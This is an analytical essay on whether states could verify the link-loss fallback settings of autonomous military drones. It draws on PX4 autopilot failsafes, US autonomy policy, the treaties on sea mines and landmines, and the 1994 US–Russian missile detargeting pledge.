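# Could states verify the fallback settings of autonomous military systems?

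## What a fallback setting is and what checking one would involve

A fallback setting is the rule that determines what an uncrewed weapon does when it loses the radio link to its operator. The rule may sit in software or in hardware. An uncrewed weapon is an aircraft, boat, ground vehicle or munition that carries arms but no crew. Many of them depend on a radio link to send data from cameras and other sensors to a distant operator and to receive orders, including the order to fire. Link loss can occur when an enemy jams the signal by drowning it in noise on the same frequency, a hill or building blocks it, the weapon travels out of range, or a hit damages the radio at either end.

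A weapon's fallback setting matters to people other than its owner. A drone that flies home when its link fails poses a different danger from one that starts looking for targets by itself, yet the two can look identical on the ground. States have spent more than a decade discussing limits on weapons that choose their own targets, mostly in Geneva, and a promise about fallback settings would be one of the narrower limits they could accept. Whether any state would make such a promise is a separate question from whether another state could check it.

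### What a weapon can do without its operator

Designers can choose from roughly six behaviours and can chain them, for example by having a drone circle for a minute and then fly home.

| Fallback | What happens after link loss | What the weapon needs on board |
|---|---|---|
| Return | It goes back to a stored position | A way of knowing where it is |
| Loiter | It circles or hovers until the link comes back | Fuel or battery to spare |
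| Land | It comes down where it is | Little beyond basic flight control |
| Self-destruct | It detonates or crashes on purpose | A charge, or a command that cuts the controls |
| Continue to a chosen target | It completes an attack that a person has already ordered | Stored coordinates, or software that can keep hold of the target |
| Search and attack | It looks for objects that match a stored description and engages them | Target recognition, and weapon release without an operator |

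Jamming can end an attack by making a weapon return, land or self-destruct, or suspend it by making the weapon loiter. This is the military case for weapons that continue an attack after losing communications. A small attack drone's link is often weakest in the final seconds, when the drone drops below the operator's line of sight and approaches any jammer protecting the target. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) lists the ability to operate where an enemy has degraded or denied communications among the reasons countries give for opposing a ban. An article in the defence journal War on the Rocks makes the same case for the United States, whose forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

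Jamming is a good reason to let a weapon finish an attack that a person has ordered, but a weaker reason to let it find new targets. A drone meant to hit the tank its operator picked needs software that tracks that tank, not software that looks for others. In practice the two kinds of software overlap, because a tracker that loses a vehicle behind trees has to recognise it when it comes out, and recognising a vehicle is a large part of searching for one. Weapons that search for targets may already exist. Some analysts put Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area before it strikes, in this class, and its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous. According to the Congressional Research Service, Israel has reportedly exported it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

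### One stored number

PX4 is an open-source autopilot for drones. It is not a weapon controller, but it is a convenient example because its developers publish exactly what happens when the link fails. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the autopilot measures how long it has been out of contact with the ground station (the operator's computer) and triggers the failsafe when that time exceeds a stored limit. By default, the aircraft then holds its position for a set number of seconds so that a person can notice and override the next step. After that, it carries out the action stored in NAV_DLL_ACT. The owner can set this to disabled, hold, return, land, disarm (which stops the motors at once) or terminate (which turns off the controllers and can release a parachute).

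NAV_DLL_ACT holds a single number, and changing it takes very little work and no new software. PX4's *Simulate Failsafes*, an older guide for developers, shows that setting it to 0 turns off the failsafe for a lost data link. An aircraft on a stored mission then continues that mission if it loses the link. Drones for government customers have the same kind of menu. According to DeltaQuad's manual page *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, the aircraft returns by default after 60 seconds without a link, but the owner can choose to have it hold, land or ignore the loss instead.

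An inspector who read only that number could still mispredict what the aircraft would do. Another parameter, COM_DLL_EXCEPT, lists flight modes in which PX4 ignores link loss, so an aircraft with its fallback set to "return" will not return if it is in an exempted mode. An owner can select termination for an aircraft that crosses its permitted boundary, but nothing will happen until the owner also resets a second parameter that works as a circuit breaker. Return mode needs a valid position. If jamming has taken out satellite navigation as well as the link, PX4 may have to land the aircraft where it is or simply let it descend. The aircraft's behaviour therefore depends on several stored values, the program that reads them and the state of the sensors at that moment.

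None of the fallback options in PX4 is an attack. But on an armed drone whose software could find and engage targets, "search and attack" could be another option in the same list, and changing a single digit would switch the setting from "return" to "search and attack".

### Parameter, code, model, mechanism

PX4 stores the owner's choice in a parameter, a value that the program looks up. A designer could store the rule elsewhere, and its location determines how easily the owner could change it later and what an inspector would have to examine.

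A fallback rule can be written into the program code. When two failsafes trigger at once, PX4 takes the more severe action, and the settings page has no option to reverse this. To change the rule, someone would have to edit the program, compile it and load it onto each aircraft. That is more work than changing a parameter, although a state with a fleet of drones will have a routine for such updates. An inspector would also have more to do, because besides reading the code, they would need some assurance that the program on the aircraft was compiled from it.

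A trained model is a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted, using example images, until the model can tell a tank from a tractor. It contains no written rules. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observes that machine learning yields software that not even the most talented engineers can decipher. This is a problem even when the fallback looks harmless. Suppose that a drone's parameter is "continue to the chosen target" and that its code does what the designers claim. If the drone loses the chosen truck in smoke and the model then identifies a different truck fifty metres away as the target, the drone will engage a target that no human chose, even though its parameters and code have not changed since the inspection.

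A physical mechanism could be a relay that keeps the firing circuit open unless the radio receiver supplies a current. An inspector can photograph a relay and trace its wires, and rewiring a thousand drones takes workshops and time. But the relay would stop every attack once the radio link was lost, including those an operator had already ordered, which are the ones armies under jamming most want to preserve.

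A drone without target recognition cannot hunt for targets, whatever its settings. If a drone already uses target recognition to point out vehicles to an operator while the link works, it may need only a changed setting to hunt when the link fails. States could therefore promise either not to have target recognition or not to let weapons use it to hunt. The first promise would give inspectors something more durable to check than a setting, but it would also rule out software that helps operators find targets and helps missiles stay on them. The second would allow those uses, but a state could quickly break it by changing a setting.

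### The rule in American policy

One concrete rule can serve as an example: *after link loss, the weapon must not select and engage a target that no human has already chosen.* This rule permits every fallback in the table except "search and attack".

The United States had almost exactly this rule from November 2012 until January 2023, in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned platforms. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive required them to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage on their own any targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The rule did not cover weapons classed as autonomous, which select targets for themselves with or without a communications link.

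The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the reissue of the directive that took effect on 25 January 2023, omits the sentence. The nearest equivalent is a general requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons complete engagements within a time and an area consistent with what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The test is now whether the weapon stays within those intentions, rather than whether it has lost its link. If a commander sends a drone to hunt inside a ten-kilometre box for an hour and the link fails after five minutes, the drone can go on hunting without breaking this requirement. The glossary still includes communications degradation and jamming among the causes of "failure", a list that Human Rights Watch (2023) traced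 back to the 2012 text. The entry adds that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets.

The old prohibition partly survives as a review requirement that depends on how a weapon is classified. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the Pentagon's senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to operate autonomously. A drone designed to hunt for targets after losing its communications link has such a mode. Unless it fits one of the exceptions, most of which concern defence against incoming attacks, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. This is consistent with the observation in War on the Rocks that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

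The directive covers the design, testing and use of American weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It leaves out mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and munitions that an operator steers by hand. The Pentagon can rewrite it without asking another government, and no other government has a right to check that American weapons comply.

The Pentagon is rewriting its directive on autonomy in weapons. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), orders an updated directive and an annual review of key guidance. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the policy has never before had a fixed revision cycle. The 90-day deadline for the update passed at the start of September, and the January 2023 version stands until the Pentagon publishes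 a replacement. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how the department would limit the risks of a revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or curtails human judgement over the use of force. An American policy that comes up for review every year is a poor basis for an international promise.

The directive is still useful for its definitions, because the example rule depends on what "chosen" means. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that states have not agreed on what selecting a target involves. An operator may tell a weapon to attack a certain type of vehicle and leave it to find one. If choosing the type counts as selection, a human has helped select that vehicle, and the example rule forbids almost nothing. The American glossary offers a stricter reading, in which an operator can select a particular formation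 of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but a model of tank is only a class. On that reading, a person must have picked out the particular vehicle or formation before the link failed.

Even the strict reading allows the machine to do a great deal. Under the Department of Defense definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank them, show them to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that the operator decides which target to engage. It may even lock on to its target after launch, if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the intended target will be in view when the seeker switches on. So a weapon that obeys the example rule and one that breaks it can share nearly all their software and differ in whether the operator or the machine chooses the target.

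### What checking would have to achieve

In arms control, verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. Mittelsteadt takes this definition from United Nations bodies and warns against confusing it with the computer science term. Computer scientists use "verification" to mean formal verification, which is showing by analysis that a program meets its specification. A state could formally verify all of its own drone software without its neighbours learning anything about it.

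No verification system catches every breach. The usual standard comes from Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, whom Mittelsteadt quotes. If the other side breaks the treaty "in any militarily significant way", the inspecting state should detect the breach in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. One drone with the wrong setting would not be militarily significant, even if it harmed people, but a thousand might be.

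The demand for timely detection is harder to meet. Building fifty forbidden missiles takes months or years, during which others may notice, but a state that already has the necessary software on a thousand drones could change their settings overnight so that they hunt for targets after losing their communications link. A rival with similar drones could change its own settings just as fast, so late detection might harm it less than late discovery of hidden missiles would. That helps only a rival with the same capability in reserve, and it doesn't protect civilians in the area. Mittelsteadt adds the more modest aim of leaving a potential cheat unsure whether anyone would find out.

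Older inspection methods offer limited help. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, written for the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, explains that traditional arms control mostly counted tanks, aircraft and missiles that inspectors could recognise on sight. Nobody can assess an uncrewed weapon's software from outside. Because owners can swap software and payloads, an inspection shows only the configuration in place at the time, and inspectors would soon be unable to keep up with a large fleet.

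Four questions bring these difficulties into a form that can be put to any treaty or technical proposal:

1. Can the rule be stated as something observable?
2. Can an inspector see the real software?
3. Does the weapon stay as inspected?
4. Would a breach leave evidence?

Compliance with a rule about human choice is hard to observe, because a choice happens in someone's head. Negotiators would need an observable substitute, such as a rule that weapon release stays locked after link loss unless the weapon holds a record of a particular target, entered by an operator while the link still worked. They would also have to agree on when a link counts as lost. In PX4, the owner sets a timeout that determines this, and a weapon with a one-hour timeout could hunt for targets for most of its flight without ever triggering its fallback.

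Alwardt doubts that states would accept deep inspection of their software, because they want others to treat their weapons as black boxes. States have a further reason to keep fallback settings secret, which is that an enemy could exploit them. An enemy who knows that a drone lands when it loses its link can jam the link to capture it, or can use jamming to send it away if they know it flies home. Even declaring the setting, without showing inspectors any more of the code, would therefore give away something of military value.

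Whether the weapon stays as inspected depends partly on where the rule is set, since a parameter is the easiest thing to change and a relay the hardest. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. It can reveal that someone has altered a program, if the inspecting state can trust the device that computes it. Before fielding an autonomous weapon subject to senior review, the US Department of Defense requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. But a government could use the same ability to quickly change a fallback setting it had promised to keep. American testers, who work for the government that owns the weapon, already examine a "state transition matrix" that describes how a weapon can pass from one operating state to another. This is close to what an inspecting state would want to see, and changes to it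 may require a full new round of operational tests.

Evidence of a breach is scarce because a forbidden strike on a vehicle that the drone found for itself can look the same from the ground as a permitted strike on a vehicle that an operator picked. The attacker's records might distinguish the two, but the attacker holds them, and any data stored on a munition may not survive the explosion. The side that jammed the link may know when it failed but will not know what the operator had ordered a minute earlier.

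## Mine treaties: rules for a weapon that has left human control

Someone lays a mine and leaves, and it explodes days or years later when a ship, vehicle or person sets it off. Governments have agreed on rules for what must happen inside a mine after the person who laid it has left, first for sea mines in 1907 and then for landmines in 1996. Neither treaty gives states a right to inspect each other's mines, so governments have more than a century of experience with fallback rules that no inspectors check.

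### The Hague rules of 1907

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which are floating charges that explode when a hull strikes them. Some drifted out to sea and kept sinking merchant ships after the war ended. In 1907, delegates at The Hague agreed Convention VIII. Its first article requires an unanchored mine to become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it has "broken loose" from its mooring, and a torpedo must do so if it misses.

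Simple mechanisms can do all of this. A floating mine can have a plug that dissolves in seawater, so that after a while the case floods and the mine sinks. In an anchored mine, the pull of the cable can hold a spring-loaded switch closed. If the cable snaps, the spring opens the switch and disconnects the detonator. A torpedo can have a valve that opens when the motor stops and lets in enough water to sink it.

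The cable of an anchored mine serves the same purpose as a drone's radio link. The mine stays armed while the cable holds and goes to a safe state when it breaks, whatever the cause. The hour allowed to a floating mine resembles the timeout in the PX4 autopilot, except that the treaty sets the limit and the owner cannot lengthen it. The article governs how a mine is built, so an engineer with a mine on a bench can check compliance by slackening the cable and seeing whether the switch opens, without having to establish what the minelayer intended.

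The convention still has large gaps. An anchored mine may stay live for as long as its mooring holds, and the states at war promise only to do "their utmost" to make such mines harmless within a limited time. States whose mines did not yet meet the standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules apply only if every state in the war has joined the convention. States must warn shipowners and other governments of dangerous waters, though a state at war may delay the warning for military reasons. After the war, each side must tell the other where it laid anchored mines off the other's coast. Neither the warnings nor the mine locations would show whether a mine meets the standard.

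*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, concludes that the convention was never strictly applicable in any war after 1907, although it influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. The convention also covers only contact mines, so its wording excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field, noise or pressure. A rule about drones that named today's radio links or target-recognition software could become outdated in the same way.

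### Failure rates in the 1996 protocol

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, regulates landmines in Protocol II. Its parties rewrote that protocol in talks in Geneva, and the resulting text, the United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), excludes anti-ship mines. Sweden and France had each drafted a protocol on naval mines for the experts who prepared the talks, but neither draft became law, and the 1907 convention remains the treaty on mines at sea.

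The amended protocol relies on two mechanisms. Self-destruction blows up the mine after a set time. Self-deactivation disables the mine when a part it needs, such as a battery, runs down permanently. Self-deactivation is the better backup because it only requires time to pass, whereas a stuck timer or a bad fuse can prevent self-destruction. However, it leaves an unexploded charge in the ground.

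The protocol's Technical Annex limits how often both mechanisms may fail. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the backup included, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine 120 days after being laid. These limits apply to all anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery. They also apply to those laid by hand, unless troops keep them inside a marked, guarded and fenced area and clear them before leaving. For anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance, the protocol requires comparable mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rate.

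Suppose an aircraft scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines and all of them arm. The rules allow up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120 days. If self-destruction only just meets its limit, the backup has to disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000, a failure rate of at most 1%. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the overall limit of 0.001 (0.10 × 0.01). This holds only if the two mechanisms fail independently. If cold weather both stops the timer and slows the draining of the battery, the failures will coincide and more than 10 mines will still work after 120 days.

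Negotiators argued over these numbers for more than a year. A January 1995 draft, printed in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996), provisionally allowed 0.1% of mines to fail to self-destruct. By October the chairman's text allowed 5%, and Russia was asking for 10%, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of States Parties to Conventional Weapons Convention* (1995), a press release on the session in Vienna. The final text allowed 10% and, perhaps in exchange, shortened the deadline for the backup from the chairman's 200 days to 120.

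An inspector could test such limits by sampling. If a mine fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* mines in a row all work is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, the inspector needs enough faultless tests to bring that chance below 5%. It takes 29 tests to show that fewer than one mine in ten fails to self-destruct, and 2,995 to show directly that fewer than one in a thousand survives. Testing the backup separately against its 1% limit takes 299, so it helps to be able to take a mine apart. One faulty mine in the sample would not prove a breach, but it would mean more testing.

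The annex also requires some of the information the tests would need. Mines made after the protocol took effect must carry the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. Forces that scatter mines from a distance must record how many they laid, of what type, when, and how long each takes to self-destruct. After the fighting ends, each side must give the other side and the UN Secretary-General its information on mines in areas it no longer controls, though it may withhold this while either side's troops are on the other's territory. With the records and a few mines from the same lot, an outside laboratory could do the tests, but the protocol does not oblige anyone to hand over mines for them.

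### The dispute over inspection

Some governments had wanted much more. The United Nations' *Rapport intérimaire du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux* (1994) contains a draft inspection system that the experts preparing the talks had produced by August 1994. Any party with evidence that someone had used mines illegally could ask for a Verification Commission to meet within a week. In one version, an inquiry would then go ahead unless two-thirds of the members present voted within 48 hours to stop it. The state under suspicion would get at least 24 hours' notice before a team of experts arrived, and no expert could come from a state in the conflict or from the state that had complained.

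The team could interview anyone with a possible connection to the violation and enter any area or installation that might hold evidence. Its hosts could shield sensitive equipment, information and places that had nothing to do with the inquiry. The experts would report within a week of leaving. The scheme was bold for a treaty on conventional weapons, but it was designed to investigate complaints about the use of mines. It did not provide for routine visits to factories or depots, where inspectors could have tested the self-destruct mechanisms before anyone laid the mines.

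The experts could not agree even on whether the protocol should have verification. In January 1995 they sent three rival texts to the review conference. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, New Zealand, Norway and the United States sponsored the Verification Commission and its fact-finding missions. Russia proposed a commission that would meet regularly in Geneva to consider annual reports but would have no power to investigate. China, Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted no commission. Under their text, each state would report once a year to the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, who would pass the report to any party that asked for it.

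A footnote to the draft recorded that "a group of countries" did not accept the concept of verification for the protocol. The footnote did not name them, but the five sponsors of the reports-only text are the obvious candidates. Several delegations insisted that this text was an alternative to the other two and could not be combined with them. The United Nations press release from Vienna lists verification among the disputes over state sovereignty, which had seemed the most sensitive issues when the session opened.

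The disputes over inspection proved easier to settle, because its supporters gave way. By midday on 12 October 1995, the only measure left in the draft was an annual conference. Delegates even deleted a non-binding paragraph that expressed a wish for a "universal and verifiable" convention. The session then collapsed over how detectable mines had to be, how reliably they had to destroy themselves, and how long states could take to comply. Russia wanted up to 15 years.

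Governments fought harder over the numbers than over whether anyone would check them, because the numbers determined which mines already in their depots would become illegal. A government that meant to ignore the limits had little reason to spend three weeks bargaining over them. Some governments evidently expected to comply, or at least did not want to be seen in breach. That is mild evidence that a technical limit can influence states without inspectors, and it fits what some governments did next.

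When talks resumed in 1996, the United States proposed an annex on compliance, but it was not adopted. The United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996) reports the complaints on the final day. Ukraine and Angola regretted the lack of verification, New Zealand called the compliance article too weak, and Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali was disappointed that states had accepted binding duties without independent checks. Ireland had come to accept the text as the most that was possible by consensus, since a single determined opponent could block a proposal. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting* (1996) records a harsher judgment from the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose representative thought that the weak limits and the "absence of verification measures" together made a significant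 fall in civilian casualties unlikely.

Two articles survived. Article 13 requires the parties to hold an annual conference and submit reports before it. The listed subjects include steps taken to meet the technical requirements, but a state may report "on any of" them, so it can report on mine clearance and omit its mines' failure rates. Article 14 requires each state to prevent and punish violations by its own people, train its forces accordingly, and consult the others about problems of interpretation or application, but it does not require a state accused of using illegal mines to let anyone see them.

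### Compliance without inspectors

The protocol took effect on 3 December 1998 and had 106 parties by July 2025, according to the United Nations' status page, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. Parties must submit their reports by 31 March each year, and the United Nations' *CCW Amended Protocol II Database* holds those submitted since 2006. A draft United Nations report shows that experts spent two days in September 2025 preparing the 27th annual conference, scheduled for that November. The conference can discuss what governments report, but it has no laboratory and no power to send anyone into the field.

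Most of what is known about compliance therefore comes from governments' own statements. On the day the conference adopted the protocol, Pakistan announced that it had frozen production of a category of remotely delivered mines because it judged that they could not meet the new limits. China said that it would stop exporting anti-personnel mines that fell short of the specifications. Other states used a clause that let them defer the self-destruction rules for older mines for up to nine years. A list kept by the Dutch government includes a declaration that Belarus made under this clause in 2004.

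These statements are weak evidence about failure rates, though they are useful and a false one would carry some political risk. Pakistan's decision suggests that its engineers took the limits seriously, but not how often the mines it kept would fail. Finding a live mine in a field does not prove that a design breaks the limit either, because if an army scattered 10,000 mines, ten may lawfully still work after 120 days. To prove a breach, someone would have to find many live mines from the same lot and know how many the army had laid.

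Mines at sea have caused a more public dispute. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian security service (FSB) said that about 420 Ukrainian mines had broken from their cables and were drifting in the Black Sea. Ukraine denied this and accused Russia of setting mines adrift deliberately. By the end of the month, the Turkish and Romanian navies had disposed of several floating mines off their coasts.

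The finds confirmed that mines were adrift, which mattered most to shipping, but did not publicly settle who had laid them. The mines appeared to be old Soviet types, and both Russia and Ukraine had inherited Soviet stocks, so the design did not show which side they came from. A drifting mine does not in itself breach the 1907 rule, because a mine whose switch opened after its cable snapped complies with the convention. To prove a breach, an investigator would have to establish that the mine had once been moored, that it could still explode when the navy found it, and whose it was. A navy that finds a mine near a shipping lane has good reason to blow it up rather than open it, which destroys the switch. Investigators who work from drone wreckage have a similar problem.

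Like the evidence, the law was unclear. The US government's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) lists 37 signatories, and Russia is not among them. The convention does not apply to a war in which one side is not a party to it. The annual conference on landmines had no jurisdiction over mines at sea. That left only customary law, and no standing body was responsible for collecting the mines and taking one apart.

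### From springs to software

The mine treaties are most useful as a model for the form of a rule. They require a machine to reach a harmless state when it loses contact with the people responsible for it, and they define that state in physical terms. A rule for drones could likewise require weapon release to lock when the radio link fails. But a lock that acted immediately would, like the relay in the firing circuit, also stop attacks that an operator had already ordered.

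The Hague convention's one-hour limit suggests a compromise. A drone could keep the ability to fire for a short fixed period after link loss, perhaps by relying on a component that drains and that only the operator's signal can recharge. Sixty seconds would often be enough to finish an attack on a vehicle the operator had picked. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in that time, so it could still find and attack something else, but it could not keep searching for hours. An inspector could check the limit with a stopwatch. This limit would be looser than the rule that a weapon must never select a new target after link loss, but far easier to observe.

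Percentage limits on failures carry over less well to software. Springs and batteries in mines fail one at a time, through rust or a bad weld, so a few hundred tests reveal a good deal about the rest of the lot. Copies of a program are identical, so they fail together. If a drone's software mishandles the loss of its link when satellite navigation fails at the same moment, every drone in the fleet will mishandle it, and 299 faultless tests with satellite navigation working will not have revealed the fault. A limit of "no more than 10%" means little for a fleet of 10,000 drones that all behave correctly on most days but all behave wrongly on the day an enemy jams both signals.

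An inspector who understood one of a set of identical drones would understand them all, but would need to know that the others really carried the same program and would go on carrying it. Mines largely avoid the problem of later changes, because once an aircraft has scattered them across a valley, their owner cannot easily reach them to lengthen a timer or fit a fresh battery. A mine that met the standard when it left the factory will usually still meet it in the ground.

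Some mines are easier to alter. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) points out that the Mine Ban Treaty, a separate agreement of 1997, prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Certain directional mines can work either way, so whether one is legal depends on whether someone has attached a tripwire or a firing switch. A drone whose fallback setting can be "return" or "search and attack" is similar. But a soldier has to walk to each mine to fit the wire, and anyone who finds the mine can see the wire. A reusable drone comes back to its owner after every flight, and a single-use drone stays with its owner until launch, so the owner of either can change the setting after an inspection without leaving any outward sign.

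## Missile detargeting and Aegis Ashore: promises that rested on software

The United States and Russia have twice since the Cold War had to decide how far to trust each other's word about data stored inside a weapon. In 1994 they promised to stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other, which meant changing the data in the missiles' guidance computers. Later, Russia complained that American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland could fire banned cruise missiles, and the United States answered that the sites lacked the software and equipment to do so. Neither case led to an inspection, but in the second the two governments nearly agreed on something an inspector could examine.

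### What the 1994 pledge changed

In the Moscow Declaration of 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin pledged to direct the "detargeting" of the strategic nuclear missiles under their command so that by 30 May "those missiles will not be targeted". The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* (1998) reproduces the wording. Strategic missiles are long-range missiles, based in silos, on vehicles or in submarines, that can reach the other country.

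Britain and Russia agreed in February to do the same by the same date, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). China and Russia signed a joint statement that year. The United States and China followed in June 1998, and an exchange at a Pentagon briefing ten days later suggests nobody had yet worked out the details.

A ballistic missile's guidance computer steers it towards coordinates stored before launch. The United States removed these coordinates from its Trident and Peacekeeper missiles. The older Minuteman III has to store some coordinates because it needs a constant reference to keep its guidance system aligned. The Pentagon set its 500 Minuteman IIIs to points in the ocean, as its spokeswoman Kathleen deLaski announced in *Defense Department Report, Tuesday, May 31* (1994).

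Accounts conflict on how Russia detargeted its missiles. Vladimir Kozin, an arms-control official at the Russian Foreign Ministry, wrote in The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* that Russia would withdraw the flight programmes from all its strategic missiles. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997) that the Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left several wartime targets in each missile's memory. He said the General Staff could use a computer network called Signal-A to re-aim every silo-based missile at the United States in ten seconds, and that American crews could re-aim theirs just as fast.

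The Russian journalist Pavel Felgenhauer gave a third version in *Strategic Detargeting*, published in The Moscow Times. He reasoned that Soviet planners had to prepare for wars against various combinations of four nuclear powers, so their missiles probably received a target along with the launch signal. If so, the Russians had very little to detarget. The three versions differ on whether a Russian missile in its silo still held an American target, which was roughly the subject of the pledge.

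On Blair's figures, the pledge added only ten seconds to the time Russia needed for a deliberate attack. That is about 1% of the roughly 15 minutes that Russian procedures allowed for launching on warning, meaning after radars detect incoming missiles but before they land. In January 1995, eight months after the detargeting deadline, a Norwegian scientific rocket put Russian forces on alert, and Yeltsin joined an emergency conference on whether to respond. Detargeting would not have prevented or meaningfully delayed a launch if he had ordered one.

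### Where an accidental missile would go

Supporters of the pledge had a better argument about accidents. They said a missile launched by a fault would no longer fly to a city or base in the other country. Blair thought this was true of American missiles but not Russian ones, because a Russian missile launched by accident or without authority would switch at launch from its zero flight plan to its primary wartime target. That might be Chicago, a missile silo in Montana, London, Paris or Beijing.

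This is a fallback setting in the strict sense. Commanders are supposed to supply a target before launch, and if they have not, a stored rule determines where the missile goes. The pledge covered the everyday setting, while the danger that supporters cited depended on the fallback. If Russia had let an American inspector read the setting on every missile, the inspector would have seen a zero flight plan each time and correctly reported that Russia was keeping its promise, without learning where a missile launched by accident would land. Reading one parameter in the PX4 autopilot can mislead in the same way, because other parts of the program determine when that parameter applies.

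The American fallback was safer, because a Minuteman launched by a fault would come down in the sea. But Blair also pointed out that a crew launching one without authority could load the wartime target first. The ocean setting therefore gave hardly any protection against deliberate misuse. An owner who means to break a promise about drones poses the same problem.

Blair's claim is hard to assess because he presented it as a finding from his own research and cited no document in his testimony. Felgenhauer's account suggests the opposite, since a missile that receives its target only with the launch signal would have no target without that signal. Felgenhauer thought the agreement made accidental nuclear war less likely, but this is hard to reconcile with his belief that Russia had changed almost nothing. Outside specialists could not establish what one of these missiles would do if launched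 by accident, and no one would launch one as a test.

Some officials overstated the benefit of detargeting. Anthony Lake, Clinton's nominee to run the CIA, told senators in March 1997 that it had greatly reduced the possibility of an accidental Russian launch. Weldon (1997), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon*, quoted this as an example of the administration misleading the public. Lake was wrong even if Blair was mistaken about the fallback, because changing a missile's target can affect where it lands but doesn't make it less likely to launch.

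Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, then tried to get an official answer. His amendment, printed with the debate in the US House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), required the president to certify whether the United States could verify the targeting of a Russian missile, how long retargeting would take, and whether a detargeted missile's fallback setting would automatically return it to an American target if it launched by accident. Ron Dellums, the Democrat who spoke against the amendment, shared Weldon's concern but objected that no president could certify such things. Congress settled for requiring a report.

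### Why nobody inspected

The pledge came with no inspections. William Perry, the US Secretary of Defense, wrote to Congress in 1996 that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting". In a May 1997 report, which legislators summarised in *Special Weapons-Related Excerpts*, the Pentagon again said that the United States could not independently verify Russia's detargeting, and that Russia could retarget its missiles within minutes. According to Weldon, the Russian general Igor Sergeyev told American television that neither country could check the other's targeting.

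These officials said that verification was impossible, or that none existed, but did not explain why the two governments had not negotiated any. Part of the reason is probably that an inspector would have had to read the guidance computer of a nuclear missile on alert. That might have exposed the real war plan, and the reading could have been out of date ten seconds later.

A stronger reason is that a state would have gained so little by cheating. Under Paul Nitze's standard, an inspecting state must detect a breach in time to deny the other side the benefit. A government planning a nuclear attack could have kept the detargeting promise until ten seconds before launch, so breaking it earlier would have brought no military benefit for an inspecting state to deny.

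That is less true of drones. A fallback setting affects every sortie in which the link fails, which could happen thousands of times in a war, and an army that secretly chose "search and attack" would gain each time. This makes cheating more tempting and detecting it more valuable.

Kozin believed that verification was difficult but possible. He described a proposal from verification specialists to fix tamper-proof tags to each missile's computer, so that the other side could check them by satellite from a distant monitoring centre. He thought this might have worked for missiles in silos or on vehicles, but probably not for those in submerged submarines. The two governments did not take up the proposal. Even a perfect tag would have given only a few seconds' more warning of an attack, and it would have created the risk of a new kind of false alarm. If a software fault had changed the readings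 for several hundred missiles at once, the officers monitoring them would have had to decide very quickly what the change meant.

The remaining benefits were mostly political. DeLaski called detargeting "an important symbolic point" and said it showed that the two countries were no longer nuclear adversaries. Kozin expected it to relieve a constant psychological pressure. These were reasonable goals in 1994, and the pledge required little sacrifice. Felgenhauer reported that Russian commanders said their forces' readiness had not suffered.

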